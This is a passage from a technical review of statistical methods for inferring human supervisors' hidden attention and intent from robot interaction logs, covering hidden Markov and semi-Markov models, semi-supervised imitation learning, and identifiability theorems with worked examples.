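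Boussemart and Cummings stopped each training run when the likelihood of the held-out people's logs began to fall, a sign that the model had started to fit quirks of the other 46. This is sensible, but an unbiased final test needs a third group of people, because the held-out logs were already used to decide when to stop.

### What the operators' logs produced

Boussemart and colleagues asked whether experts should label the hidden states instead of having EM infer them. For the supervised version, they derived four labels from an analysis of the task (normal navigation, monitoring, image search, and navigation to avoid threats), applied them to the log, and estimated the model's probabilities by counting. The labels covered about 80 percent of the log, and the researchers discarded the rest. They also tried a "smooth" supervised method, which adjusts the probabilities gradually and needed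 a lot of hand-tuning. For the unsupervised version, they gave EM only the event codes.

The logs were more likely under the unsupervised model than under either supervised model. The unsupervised model also had a state that the supervised models lacked, which combined work with the high-altitude drones and image searches by the underwater vehicles. Its other three states concerned the medium-altitude drones, and the researchers interpreted them as engaging targets, navigating, and checking vehicle health.

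The researchers conclude that supervised learning is probably the wrong tool, because nobody can observe an operator's state well enough to label it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compares the methods by likelihood, which favours EM because EM maximizes likelihood. The researchers also supplied the labels themselves, since nobody had yet worked as the single operator of such a team, and they accept that better labels might have changed the result. Likelihood is a good guide for predicting the next click, but a model can predict clicks well with states that match nothing the operators had in mind, so learning an operator's intent requires some independent evidence of what it was.

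In his thesis, Boussemart fitted HMMs to data from the same experiment and got eight states instead of four. Two concerned the underwater vehicles, two the high-altitude drones and four the medium-altitude drones. Operators tended to alternate between selecting on the map and processing a target for one type of vehicle before moving on to another. The difference from the four-state result suggests that the number of states depends as much on the fitting procedure as on the operators.

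### What explicit durations added

Boussemart and Cummings then fitted hidden semi-Markov models to the half-second version of the log. The best model had five states, which they interpreted as planning for each of the three vehicle types and image search for the two types that do it. Planning lasted about 8 seconds on average and image search about 25 seconds. After an image search with a medium-altitude drone, there was a 0.79 probability that the next state was planning for the same type of drone. This is consistent with operators sending a vehicle to its next target as soon as it is free.

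These durations are new information, but they did not improve the prediction of the next event. The researchers scored each prediction from 50 to 100, giving 100 if the model's first choice was right, 90 if its second was, and 50 if the event was not among its top five. The eight-state HMM averaged 83.0 and the best semi-Markov model about 79. A model that ranked the 24 symbols at random would average about 56, not the 50 that the researchers describe as no better than chance.

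The semi-Markov model scored 97.3 for timing alone, but that score gives full marks to any event within one standard deviation of the predicted time. About two thirds of events would fall in that window if the durations followed a bell curve. With the window narrowed to 0.03 standard deviations or less, the score fell to between 55 and 60. The model can predict roughly how long an image search will take, but not to the second.

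Modeling durations adds many parameters. An HMM with n states and d possible observations has n + n² + dn parameters, for the starting probabilities, the transition table and the emission table respectively. A semi-Markov model that gives each duration up to M steps its own probability adds nM more. These formulas include entries that the sum-to-one rule fixes, so they give 32 parameters for the delivery robot's supervisor, of which 23 are free. The longest image search lasted 45 seconds, which makes M = 90.

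| Model, with d = 24 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| HMM, 8 states | 8 + 64 + 192 = 264 |
| Semi-Markov, 5 states, separate probability for each duration | 5 + 25 + 120 + 450 = 600 |
| Semi-Markov, 5 states, one bell curve per state | 5 + 25 + 120 + 10 = 160 |

The logs contain 3,420 events. Each visit to a state involves at least one event, so there are fewer than eight visits on average for estimating each of the 450 duration probabilities, and many will have none. Describing each state's durations by a mean and a standard deviation instead reduces the 450 numbers to ten, and by the researchers' criterion these smaller models score better than the full version at every size. There are also too few events to fit a separate model for each operator, since each would supply about 71 events for estimating 264 numbers.

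In *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) give a formula for how many observations are needed to estimate a transition probability to a given accuracy. Being 95 percent sure that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value takes 73,777 observations of the corresponding state and robot action. A tighter version of the same bound requires about a quarter as many, and loosening the tolerance to 0.1 divides the number by 100. The calculation assumes that the modeller can see the states and count the transitions directly, and each observation provides less information when the states are hidden.

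### When some of the intents are known

EM can use logs in which only some steps are labeled. If the supervisor occasionally tells the robot which shelf they want, the posterior at those steps is set to one for that shelf and zero for the others, and EM estimates the posteriors at the remaining steps. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) introduces the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL) for this situation. BTIL gives each team member their own hidden state, such as the box they plan to fetch next, which can differ from their teammate's.

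BTIL replaces EM's single best estimate of each table with a probability distribution over possible tables. Before seeing any data, each row has a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a handful of imaginary observations. Fitting then adds the expected counts from the log:

w = u + expected count

where u is the imaginary count for one entry and w its updated value. This steadies the estimates when data are scarce. In the three-second example, one imaginary observation of each response would have moved the estimate for "nothing" only to 0.44 instead of 0.62. BTIL alternates this update with forward and backward passes that take the recorded situation and the team's actions as inputs. It is an approximation, known as mean-field variational inference, because it treats the uncertainty about the hidden states as independent of the uncertainty about the tables. As with other parallel chains, the cost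 of the passes grows exponentially, here with the size of the team.

To test BTIL on people, the researchers had 33 participants carry boxes or rubbish bags across a small grid with a simulated robot. From time to time, they asked participants to click on their next destination, to learn what they intended. The table gives the share of time steps at which the fitted model inferred the wrong destination.

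| Share of the training data with intent labels | Boxes (both must lift) | Bags (one can lift) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50 percent | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 20 percent | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Random policy | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Removing four fifths of the labels lowered performance by only 6 percentage points in the box task and 12 in the bag task. In simulations of the bag task, adding 180 unlabelled runs to 20 labelled ones cut the error in one agent's learned policy from 0.20 to 0.05, where 0 is a perfect match. However, intent was unusually clear-cut in the task because participants could pick up only the item they had selected, which gave them a definite destination at every step and a reason to stick to it. A stockroom supervisor, by contrast, may have only a vague preference between two shelves.

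### Matching how often things happen

BTIL stores a probability for every combination of situation and intent, about 200,000 of them in the box task, so it can't handle a continuous situation such as the position of a robot arm. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) uses neural networks instead of tables. It also trains the model so that running it in the task produces the same situations, actions and intents as often as they occurred with the person, whereas EM fits the model to make each recorded action probable.

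The difference matters when a model has to act by itself. A model that copies a driver well at each moment can still drift slightly, reach a position that never appears in the log, and do something absurd there. Seo and Unhelkar criticize earlier hierarchical methods based on direct copying for this problem, including one by Zhang and Paschalidis.

Each round of IDIL first infers the most probable sequence of intents for each recorded run, then runs the current model in the task to collect new examples. Next, it adjusts the policy so that combinations of situation, action and intent occur as often as they do in the log. Last, it adjusts the rule for changing intent so that the frequencies of combinations of situation, intent and previous intent also match. The IDIL paper proves that a model that reproduces both sets of frequencies exactly also reproduces the frequencies of combinations of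 all four quantities.

The first test of IDIL used a simulated agent that visits several landmarks in any order. With three landmarks, the recorded agent scored 22.3 and IDIL, which was trained to copy it, scored 20.6. IQ-Learn, a method that doesn't model hidden intents, scored 6.1, because the recorded agent did opposite things in the same place depending on which landmark it was heading for. With five landmarks, the recorded agent scored 40.1 and IDIL scored 27.9. IDIL's score rose to 32.8 when a fifth of the runs had intent labels.

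The results were different on the human data from the box task, where IDIL matched the participants' performance but so did IQ-Learn. Doing a task as well as a person is therefore no evidence that a model has recovered what the person intended. When the researchers checked intent directly, IDIL with a fifth of the labels was right at 60 percent of time steps, compared with 20 percent for guessing. BTIL had an error rate of 0.20 on the same task, which means it was right 80 percent of the time. The two tests were not designed to be compared, but they give no reason to prefer IDIL, the neural method, over BTIL when the task is small enough to use tables.

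IDIL also needs a simulator in which to run the model, and the designer has to list the possible intents in advance. The researchers prove that, under certain approximations and with small enough adjustments, no round moves the model further from its target. The method can still settle on a local optimum.

### Treating each intent as a goal

A table or a network records what people do under each intent without explaining it. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, instead represent each intent as a reward function, and assume that the individual usually picks actions that lead to more reward. In each situation s, the probability of action a is

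π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) ÷ Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run reward expected after taking that action. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, uses the same forward and backward passes as Baum-Welch and updates the starting and transition probabilities in the same way. Only the emission step differs. For each intent, the method samples the recorded actions according to how likely they were to have come from that intent, and then finds the reward function that best explains the sample.

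Rewards can help predict what people would do in situations that never appear in the log. If the supervisor wants parcels on shelf A, the robot can work out how they would probably steer at a junction it has never visited. This requires assuming that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly.

So far, the method has been fitted to real data only from mice. In a maze with 127 junctions and one source of water, it split the behaviour of thirsty mice into two intents, which the researchers named "thirsty" (going to the water) and "tired" (going back to the entrance). For these mice, the model that switches between two intents predicted held-out paths better than a model in which rewards change gradually.

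### Choosing the number of states

Adding states to an HMM lets it fit the training log at least as well, so the likelihood of that log can't show when to stop adding them. The most direct check is the likelihood of logs from people the model has not seen. This likelihood rises while new states capture general patterns and falls once they capture quirks of the training log. Zhu and colleagues used this check in a second experiment with mice to decide how many past trials the model should remember. Three was best, and models with longer memories predicted new sessions less well.

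When there are too few people to hold many out, modellers often use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 log L + P log K

Here P is the number of parameters and K the number of observations, and a lower score is better. In the drone data, going from four states to five adds 34 parameters. With 3,420 events, this raises the penalty by 34 × 8.14, or about 277, so the fifth state has to raise log L by at least 138 to improve the score. Scores can be compared only between models fitted to the same coding of the log. The best HMM scored about 13,400 and the best semi-Markov model about 110,000, but Boussemart and Cummings point out that the log used for the semi-Markov model had been cut into far more steps.

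BIC only ranks the candidate models, and all of them may be bad. Boussemart therefore also generated artificial logs from the chosen models and found no significant difference in event frequencies between these and the real logs. This is a fairly weak test, because a model could match every frequency and still get the order of events wrong.

With a nonparametric prior, the number of states doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Such priors allow unlimited states but favour using fewer, so the data determine how many the model uses. Zheng and colleagues applied a model with this kind of prior to four recordings of a person in a driving simulator, with markers on both hands and the steering wheel, and found six patterns of movement. A person still had to inspect and name the patterns. Zhu and colleagues object that simpler priors of this kind often create redundant states and switch rapidly between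 them, and that the better ones require a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues' model counteracts the rapid switching with an explicit bias towards staying in the same state.

Choosing the number of intents usually takes some judgement. In their second mouse experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that BIC supported either two or three intents, and chose three because that made more biological sense. For a shared-control system, a reasonable rule is to keep two states separate only if the machine would act differently in them.

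### One model for everyone, or one for each person

The MIT models pool all operators' logs, as if one person had produced them. Pooling makes the most of scarce data, but the hidden states may then capture differences between people rather than changes in each person over time. Suppose some supervisors correct the robot constantly and others, just as attentive, almost never do. A pooled model with two attention states will tend to classify those who rarely correct it as "distracted" for the whole session.

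Fitting each person separately avoids this if there is enough data. But EM numbers its states arbitrarily, so one person's state 1 may correspond to another's state 3. A common fix is to fit the pooled model first and start each individual fit from its parameters.

A multilevel model gives each person their own probabilities but assumes that these vary around a group average, and it estimates the average and the spread together. Suppose that, on average across the group, a watching supervisor does nothing 60 percent of the time, and the spread between people gives this average the weight of 20 observations, 12 of them of doing nothing. If a new supervisor does nothing in 9 of their first 10 watching seconds, the estimate for them is (12 + 9) ÷ (20 + 10) = 0.70, well below their observed rate of 0.9. After 100 seconds at the same rate, it becomes (12 + 90) ÷ (20 + 100) = 0.85. The robot's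 estimate therefore starts at the group average and moves towards the person's own rate as evidence accumulates.

People may also differ in which states they have. Zheng and colleagues' model allows for this by sharing one library of movement patterns across all recordings, with each recording using its own subset and its own transition probabilities. A driver who never answers the phone then lacks that state, and their data do not distort the estimates for drivers who do.

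## When do the logs determine the hidden states, and when do they not?

Suppose the delivery robot's log records only whether the supervisor steers in each second, and the supervisor steers 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that whether the supervisor is watching in one second doesn't depend on whether they were watching in earlier ones. In one model, the supervisor watches 50 percent of the time and steers with probability 0.7 when watching and 0.1 when distracted, so the overall steering rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. In another, the supervisor watches 75 percent of the time and steers with probability 0.5 when watching and 0.1 when distracted, so the rate is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4 as well. Because the seconds are independent, only the overall steering rate can be learned from a log of any length, and both models fit that rate exactly.

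The models still lead to different beliefs about whether the person is watching. After a second without steering, the probability is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 25 percent under the 50 percent model, and 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 62.5 percent under the 75 percent model. Neither a longer log nor a better fitting method than EM would help the modeller choose between them.

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine a single set of parameters, apart from the naming of the states. Names are excepted because swapping "watching" and "distracted" throughout the tables leaves the probability of every log unchanged, which is called label switching. A model with r hidden states has r! possible namings, or 24 for the four joint states of intent and attention. Cole (2019), in *Parameter redundancy and identifiability in hidden Markov models*, gives an example using a two-state model of the number of large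 earthquakes each year. The likelihood has two equally high peaks, one with average rates of 15.47 and 26.13 for states 1 and 2, and one with the rates swapped. Requiring state 1 to have the lower rate removes the duplicate. For the robot, the equivalent is to define "watching" as the state with more steering. This assumes that people steer more when they are watching, which cannot be confirmed from the logs.

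A program that only forecasts the next command could use either the 50 percent or the 75 percent model. The choice matters when a machine acts on the hidden state itself, or behaves in new ways that make the old log unreliable.

### How persistence helps

A person's attention usually lasts longer than a second, so steering actions tend to cluster in the log. Someone who has just steered was probably watching and probably still is, which makes them more likely than usual to steer again.

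Write w for the share of time spent watching, and p and q for the steering rates when watching and distracted. Let λ be the persistence of attention, which is one minus the two switching probabilities (of looking away when watching and of looking up when distracted). If the person is watching now, the probability that they are watching k seconds later is w + (1 − w)λᵏ. The covariance between steering now and steering k seconds later is the amount by which the probability of steering at both times exceeds what independence would give:

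(p − q)² · [w(w + (1 − w)λᵏ) − w²] = (p − q)² · w(1 − w) · λᵏ

The lag-one covariance is therefore (p − q)²w(1 − w)λ, and the lag-two covariance is λ times that, so dividing the second by the first gives λ. If λ is zero, every covariance is zero and the log again determines only the steering rate.

Suppose the person in the 50 percent model looks away with probability 0.1 and looks up with probability 0.1, so λ = 0.8. The lag-one covariance of steering is then 0.36 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.072. In the 75 percent model it is 0.16 × 0.1875 × λ, which cannot exceed 0.03 however persistent attention is. The person therefore steers in two consecutive seconds 23.2 percent of the time under the 50 percent model and at most 19 percent under the 75 percent model, so a long enough log would distinguish the two models.

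### Why pairs of observations are not enough

The model has four unknowns, but the steering rate and the covariances supply only three numbers: the average, λ, and the product (p − q)²w(1 − w). For the log just described, all three numbers fit a person who watches anywhere from 20 to 64 percent of the time, if p and q change to match. The table compares the 50 percent model with a 36 percent model.

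| | 50 percent model | 36 percent model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering rate when watching | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Steering rate when distracted | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| Persistence λ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Steers in a given second | 40% | 40% |
| Steers in two consecutive seconds | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Steers in seconds 1 and 3 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Steers in three consecutive seconds | 14.5% | 15.5% |

The models give the same probabilities for any pair of seconds, however far apart, but different probabilities for runs of three. The covariance between two seconds depends on the squared difference between the steering rates, so it is the same whether the person has rare bursts of heavy steering or rare lulls. The corresponding quantity for three consecutive seconds is the product (p − q)³w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)λ², where the sign of 1 − 2w depends on which state is rarer. This product is zero for the 50 percent model and about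 0.010 for the 36 percent model.

*On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) cites a classical theorem that if two HMMs with n and n′ states produce different distributions over observation sequences, they give different probabilities to some sequence of at most n + n′ − 1 observations. For two two-state models, that length is three, so longer runs would add precision but could not reveal a difference that runs of three had missed.

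The same thing happens with more states. The frequencies of pairs form a two-way table, which in an HMM is a product of matrices and can usually be factorised in many ways. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Masked prediction tasks* that HMMs with different parameters can give identical perfect predictions both between neighbouring observations and between observations two steps apart. The frequencies of triples form a three-way table, which under suitable conditions has only one decomposition. The table can be decomposed because the three observations in an HMM are independent given the middle hidden state.

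Their results also show that assumptions about the form of the data can help make a model identifiable. If each observation is a continuous measurement with bell-shaped noise of known spread, and the states' average signals all have the same known length, predicting one observation from its neighbour is enough. A modeller who treats steering angle this way gets identifiability partly from the assumed shape of the noise.

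### The general theorem

The standard result for HMMs with any number of states comes from Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. An HMM with r hidden states and κ possible observations is generically identifiable, up to label switching, from the probabilities of runs of 2k + 1 consecutive observations, provided that

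C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The proof splits each run into the k observations before the middle, the middle one, and the k after it, and then applies a theorem about three-way tables by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. The left-hand side counts the different collections of k observations, ignoring their order. The proof needs at least as many of these as there are hidden states.

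The delivery robot's supervisor has four hidden states and three possible responses. With k = 1 there are three collections, too few for four states. With k = 2 there are six, so runs of five seconds suffice. The 60-state version with ten shelves requires k = 10 and runs of 21 seconds. Three responses can form about ten billion different runs of that length, so no real log could supply accurate frequencies for them all.

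"Generically" means that the theorem allows exceptions, but these have measure zero, as a line has zero area within a square. Parameters picked at random would almost surely avoid them. Allman and colleagues conclude that generic identifiability is usually enough for analysing data. But modellers of people restrict the parameters by setting probabilities to zero, making two states share a row of a table, or having intent and attention change independently. Each restriction confines the model to a set of parameters that itself has measure zero, so all the parameters in that set may be exceptions.

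Other theorems give conditions that a modeller can check for a particular model. Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, show that a model with K states is identifiable from runs of 2K + 1 observations if the process has settled into its long-run behaviour, the emission distributions all differ, and the transition table is ergodic and has full rank. Ergodic means that the person can get from any state to any other and does not cycle through them on a fixed schedule. Full rank means that no row of the table is a weighted combination of the others. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) needs only three consecutive observations, but it also requires that no emission distribution be a weighted combination of the others. A model with four hidden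 states and three possible responses cannot meet this requirement.

The rank condition can fail in practice when a modeller splits a state too finely. Suppose "distracted" is split into "on the phone" and "daydreaming", and each distracted second is equally likely to be either, regardless of what came before. The two states then have identical transition rows. If the person steers 10 percent of the time when distracted, we cannot tell from the log whether they steer 0 and 20 percent of the time in the two states or 5 and 15 percent. This is the same problem as in the memoryless example, even though the rest of the model has memory.

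### Hidden states that look alike

Two hidden states are aliased if they have identical emission probabilities. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (Weiss and Nadler, 2015) gives the example of a robot that gets the same sensor readings in two different places. The logs can still provide evidence that aliased states are separate if different things tend to happen before and after them. If the same things happen after both states with the same probabilities, merging them into one doesn't change the probability of any log.

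The logs may not determine the hidden states even when no two states can be merged. Weiss and Nadler prove that, under standard conditions, a model with exactly two aliased states and no zeros in its transition table has infinitely many equivalents. The earlier delivery robot example has this form. A distracted supervisor behaves the same way whichever shelf they want, so "wants A, distracted" and "wants B, distracted" are aliased.

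The table compares that example with two other models that give every possible log exactly the same probability.

| Chance of a change of mind when the person | Original | Changes on looking up | Changes on looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps watching | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Looks away | 5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Stays distracted | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Looks up | 5% | 9.5% | 0% |

All three models give a 9.5 percent chance that someone who looks away for a single second comes back wanting the other shelf. The log doesn't show when the change happened, because steering during the distraction is unrelated to intent. But the models disagree about a person who wanted A and has just looked away. The probability that they still want A is 95 percent under the original model, 100 percent if changes happen on looking up, and 90.5 percent if they happen on looking away. A robot deciding whether to carry on to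 shelf A could not use the log to choose between these figures.

The original model's answer depends on the assumption that changes of mind are unrelated to attention. People probably change their minds more often when they look up, since they have to look at a shelf to learn that it is full, but this argument is based on knowledge of stockrooms rather than on the log.

### Ambiguities in models of people

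Some ambiguities come from which statistics the modeller chooses to match. A supervisor who steers towards A on half their visits to a junction and towards B on the rest may be choosing afresh each time, or may be filling shelf A in the morning and shelf B in the afternoon. Both patterns produce the same frequencies of situations and actions, and differ only in the order of events. Seo and Unhelkar acknowledge that several intent models can share the same frequencies, which is why IDIL also matches the frequencies of intents. But when the log has no labels, the algorithm estimates the intents itself, so matching them adds no independent evidence.

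In pooled logs, inattentive people can look like people who rarely intervene, and the two are hardest to tell apart when attention changes slowly. *Dealing with separation problem in hidden Markov models with covariates* (Brusa, Pennoni and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states to represent unmeasured differences between individuals, who can move between states over time. The same mathematics can therefore describe either lapses of attention or lasting habits. Suppose each session lasts ten minutes, as in the drone study, and people switch between paying attention and not paying attention once every 20 minutes on average. About 61 percent of sessions would then contain no switch. Those sessions would look the same if half of the supervisors always steered a lot and the other half always steered little.

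Longer sessions help because the covariance between distant moments falls towards zero if attention changes but stays constant if the difference is permanent. Recording the same people on several days helps more. Someone who steered little on Monday because they were distracted may steer a lot on Tuesday, while someone reluctant to intervene will probably steer little on both days.

The deepest of these ambiguities is between what people want and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which describes what someone wants, and a planning algorithm, which turns wants into actions. They prove that behaviour alone does not determine which pair produced it. Observing the person in more environments does not solve the problem, and preferring simpler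 explanations does not either, since the true pair can remain indistinguishable from others that would lead to very bad decisions. They conclude that the observer needs "normative" assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

A similar ambiguity arises in the robot's model when a supervisor mostly steers towards B. The supervisor may want B and steer well, or want A and reliably steer the wrong way. Swapping the shelf names in the hidden states turns one explanation into the other. Statisticians call this label switching and usually treat it as harmless because the names are arbitrary, but here the name determines where the parcel goes.

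In a milder version of the problem, only the strength of the preference is unclear. In the reward-based models of the mouse experiments, the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference in their long-run rewards. If someone chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, the difference is 1. But if the model also lets people vary in how consistently they follow their rewards, the log determines only the product of reward difference and consistency. A mild preference pursued carefully (a difference of 1 and a consistency of 1) then predicts the same choices as a strong preference pursued carelessly (10 and 0.1). Cole calls a model "parameter redundant" when fewer parameters could describe it equally well, as is the case here. The distinction matters for a robot that corrects mistakes, because overriding a careless choice may help, but overriding a mild preference does not.

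A designer can reply that the theorem concerns an agent of unknown rationality, whereas people supervising a robot usually steer towards the shelf they want. That assumption is reasonable, but it is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, so the disagreement is only about how risky it is. The designer can also measure competence separately by having supervisors first practise with assigned shelves, counting how often they steer correctly, and using those rates in the model. This assumes that people steer equally well when they choose the shelf themselves.

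These replies are most convincing when mistakes are occasional and random, because the more frequent choice is then still a good guide to intent. They are weakest when mistakes are systematic, since a supervisor facing the robot, for example, can confuse its left with their own. A model built on the assumption that the supervisor is competent will then assign steadily higher probability to the wrong shelf.

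### Exact failure and flat likelihoods

A model can be identifiable in theory even when a real log is too short to estimate it well. The 50 percent and 36 percent models differ by one percentage point in how often the person steers three times in a row. Detecting that difference from this statistic alone would take about 4,700 separate three-second stretches, or nearly four hours of supervision. A full likelihood calculation also uses longer patterns and could need less data, but with only ten minutes, the likelihood would be almost the same for a wide range of values for the share of time the person spends watching.

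Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, work out how much data a two-state model needs as it approaches the point where its parameters can no longer be learned. The model approaches that point when the person is almost always in one state, when attention barely persists from one step to the next, or when the two states produce almost the same behaviour. A single quantity measures the distance from that point in all three cases, and for yes-or-no observations it equals twice the lag-one covariance derived above.

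The amount of data needed rises steeply near that point. In the worst case, halving the difference in behaviour between the states multiplies the data needed to estimate the emission probabilities to a given accuracy by 16. For the transition probabilities, the factor is between 16 and 64. Halving the persistence also multiplies the data needed for the emission probabilities by 16. These limits apply to any method, and Abraham and colleagues argue that when EM behaves badly in this region, it does so mainly because it lacks information, not because of a defect in EM. *Frontiers to the learning of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2023) extends the analysis to continuous measurements.

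The time step also affects this distance, and thinning the log could lose most of the evidence about attention. If the robot recorded only one second in every ten, the persistence between records would fall from 0.8 to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the lag-one covariance would fall from 0.072 to about 0.010.

A modeller can check for flatness by fixing one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting the likelihood of each fit. If this likelihood profile is completely flat, the data do not determine the parameter. Two equal peaks usually mean label switching. Cole points out that it can be hard to tell an exactly flat profile from a nearly flat one. The difference matters because more of the same data will eventually sharpen a nearly flat profile but never an exactly flat one.

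Automatic checks are less reliable. One common check is whether the likelihood has zero curvature in some direction at its peak, as it does when the model is parameter redundant. In simulations of an identifiable two-state model, Cole found that this check wrongly indicated redundancy in 47 percent of runs with ten observations and in none with 50 or more. Confidence intervals computed from the same curvature were far too narrow. With 500 observations, only 5 percent of simulations gave intervals that contained the true value. Small standard errors are therefore weak evidence that estimates are accurate, although large ones, like those of a trust model fitted in one of the later experiments with people, are a warning sign.

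Sparse yes-or-no data can also produce extreme estimates. If a log contains no steering in the seconds that EM assigns to "distracted", the fitted steering rate for that state can go to zero. A single steer would then make the robot certain that the person was watching. Brusa and colleagues describe this problem and counter it with a penalty that pulls the effects of the states towards their average. The penalty makes the estimates more stable, but in an unidentifiable model it would only determine which of the equally good answers the fit returns.

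### What a modeller can do about it

Labels are the most direct remedy. If someone checked whether the supervisor was watching in 100 randomly chosen seconds, the 50 percent model would predict about 50 positive checks and the 75 percent model about 75, each give or take about ten. The checks would distinguish the two models in the opening example, which no amount of unlabelled data could do. Labels also show which hidden state is which, and asking distracted people which shelf they want would show when they change their minds. But asking draws their attention back to the robot, so the labels may describe people who are more attentive than they were in the log.

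A second signal can also help identify the hidden states, without interrupting anyone. Allman and colleagues showed for unordered data that three yes-or-no signals are generically enough to identify two hidden states from single moments, even if a person's attention doesn't depend on their earlier attention. The signals might be steering, looking at the screen, and having a hand on the controls. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) gives conditions for identifying HMMs with several observers. These results require the signals to be independent once the hidden state is known, which is doubtful for gaze and steering because people tend to look where they steer. A second signal must also differ between the states it is meant to distinguish. For example, gaze may show that someone is distracted, but not which shelf they want.

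**Known structure** reduces the number of unknowns. If an experiment had established that distracted supervisors steer 10 percent of the time, the average and the covariances at lags one and two would determine everything else, giving a watching share of 50 percent and a steering rate of 70 percent among watching supervisors. But if the true model were the one with a 36 percent watching share, in which distracted supervisors steer 17.5 percent of the time, the incorrect 10 percent constraint would still produce that single answer, which would match every pair of observations perfectly despite being wrong.

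Constrained models also need their own identifiability theorems, because a constrained model may lie entirely within the exceptions to a general theorem. Liu, Culpepper and Chen (2023) give such theorems in *Identifiability of Hidden Markov Models for Learning Trajectories in Cognitive Diagnosis*, for models in which a student's hidden state is the set of skills they have mastered. Three rounds of testing are enough to identify one of these models if each skill has a question that requires that skill alone and every other question requires at least one skill. With two single-skill questions for each skill, two rounds are enough. A designer of shared control could similarly include some responses that depend only on attention, such as acknowledging a chime, and others that depend mainly on intent.

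Varied inputs make hidden states easier to tell apart. While the robot drives down a corridor that leads to both shelves, a watching supervisor behaves the same way whether they want A or B, but at the junction their behaviour depends on which shelf they want. Two states of an input-output HMM are aliased only if they produce the same behaviour under every input, so a log in which the robot sometimes turned each way is much more informative than one in which it always went to A. A robot can also vary its actions deliberately to learn more, though this somewhat reduces its performance on the task.

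Differences between people can themselves be a source of information. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, considers recordings that show what happened and who was in control, but not what they did. In a video of a television that changes channel, one cannot tell whether a viewer is using a remote control or the set is faulty. If the channel changes more often with some viewers than with others, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, the viewers must be responsible. In symbols, for situation o, next situation o′, hidden action a and person e,

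P(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ P(o′ | o, a) · P(a | o, e)

The first factor in the sum is the same for everyone, and the second varies from person to person. Schur proves that both factors are identifiable, up to the naming of the actions, if there are at least as many people as actions and behaviour is sufficiently varied. A few labelled examples then determine the names. With only one person, the factors are generally not identifiable.

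The theorem concerns hidden actions, and applying it to hidden attention requires stronger assumptions than it may seem. Supervisors would have to differ in how often they watch, but all share one steering rate when watching and another when distracted. Suppose four supervisors steer 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time. The method chooses the least extreme effects that can explain the data, so it would set the two rates at 10 and 70 percent. That is correct only if one supervisor never watches and another always does. The method also fails if some people are more willing to intervene than others, a difference that is easy to confuse with attention.

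It is worth testing whether the chosen remedies work, but there is no quick general method for checking identifiability exactly. Zubia and Jansen prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a given HMM with finitely many states and observations is identifiable, but that the problem is coNP-hard even when the unknown entries of the tables are all independent. So no algorithm can be fast on every model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

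A recovery test is the practical substitute. The modeller picks plausible parameters, simulates as many logs as the real study has, with the same length and inputs, and fits the model to them from many starting points. If the fitted parameters scatter widely around the known ones, the estimates from the real logs deserve no more trust. Repeating the test with ten times as much data helps to explain the scatter, which shrinks if the likelihood was merely flat and persists if the model is unidentifiable.

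For shared control, some errors in the tables make no difference to what the robot does, so the recovery test should also compare the robot's beliefs and actions with those it would have under the true parameters. Because the simulated supervisors are built to follow the model, passing the test can show that the logs would be sufficient if people behaved that way, but it can't show that real people do behave that way.

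## How accurately can intent be inferred from actions?

To measure accuracy, experimenters have to know what each person intended. They can assign the goal, ask people what they are doing, as Seo and Unhelkar did, or label recordings afterwards. An accuracy figure also depends on how many goals there were to choose from, how often each one occurs, and how early the estimate came. If a system identifies the right shelf only as the person puts the parcel on it, the estimate comes too late to guide the agent.

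The results below all come from people, not simulated users, but some of these people controlled simulated robots, and some tests replayed recordings instead of running live.

### Tracking two levels of intent

In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2022) studied a person and a robot arm assembling four pairs of electrical connectors. The person lines up the pairs in any order, and the robot pushes the two halves of each pair together. The robot has the positions of the pairs but not the order. Sometimes a push fails, and the person guides the arm to the right spot by hand.

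The Hierarchical Intention Tracking filter estimates intent at two levels. The upper level is whether the person wants to work undisturbed ("coexistence") or guide the arm by hand ("cooperation"). The lower level is whether their hand is heading toward one of the pairs, the area with the loose parts, or the robot's gripper. At each level, intent stays the same from one update to the next with a fixed probability, and the other options share the remainder equally, so one number replaces the whole transition table.

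The emission model is a motion predictor:

x′ = x + d · (g − x) ÷ ‖g − x‖ + w

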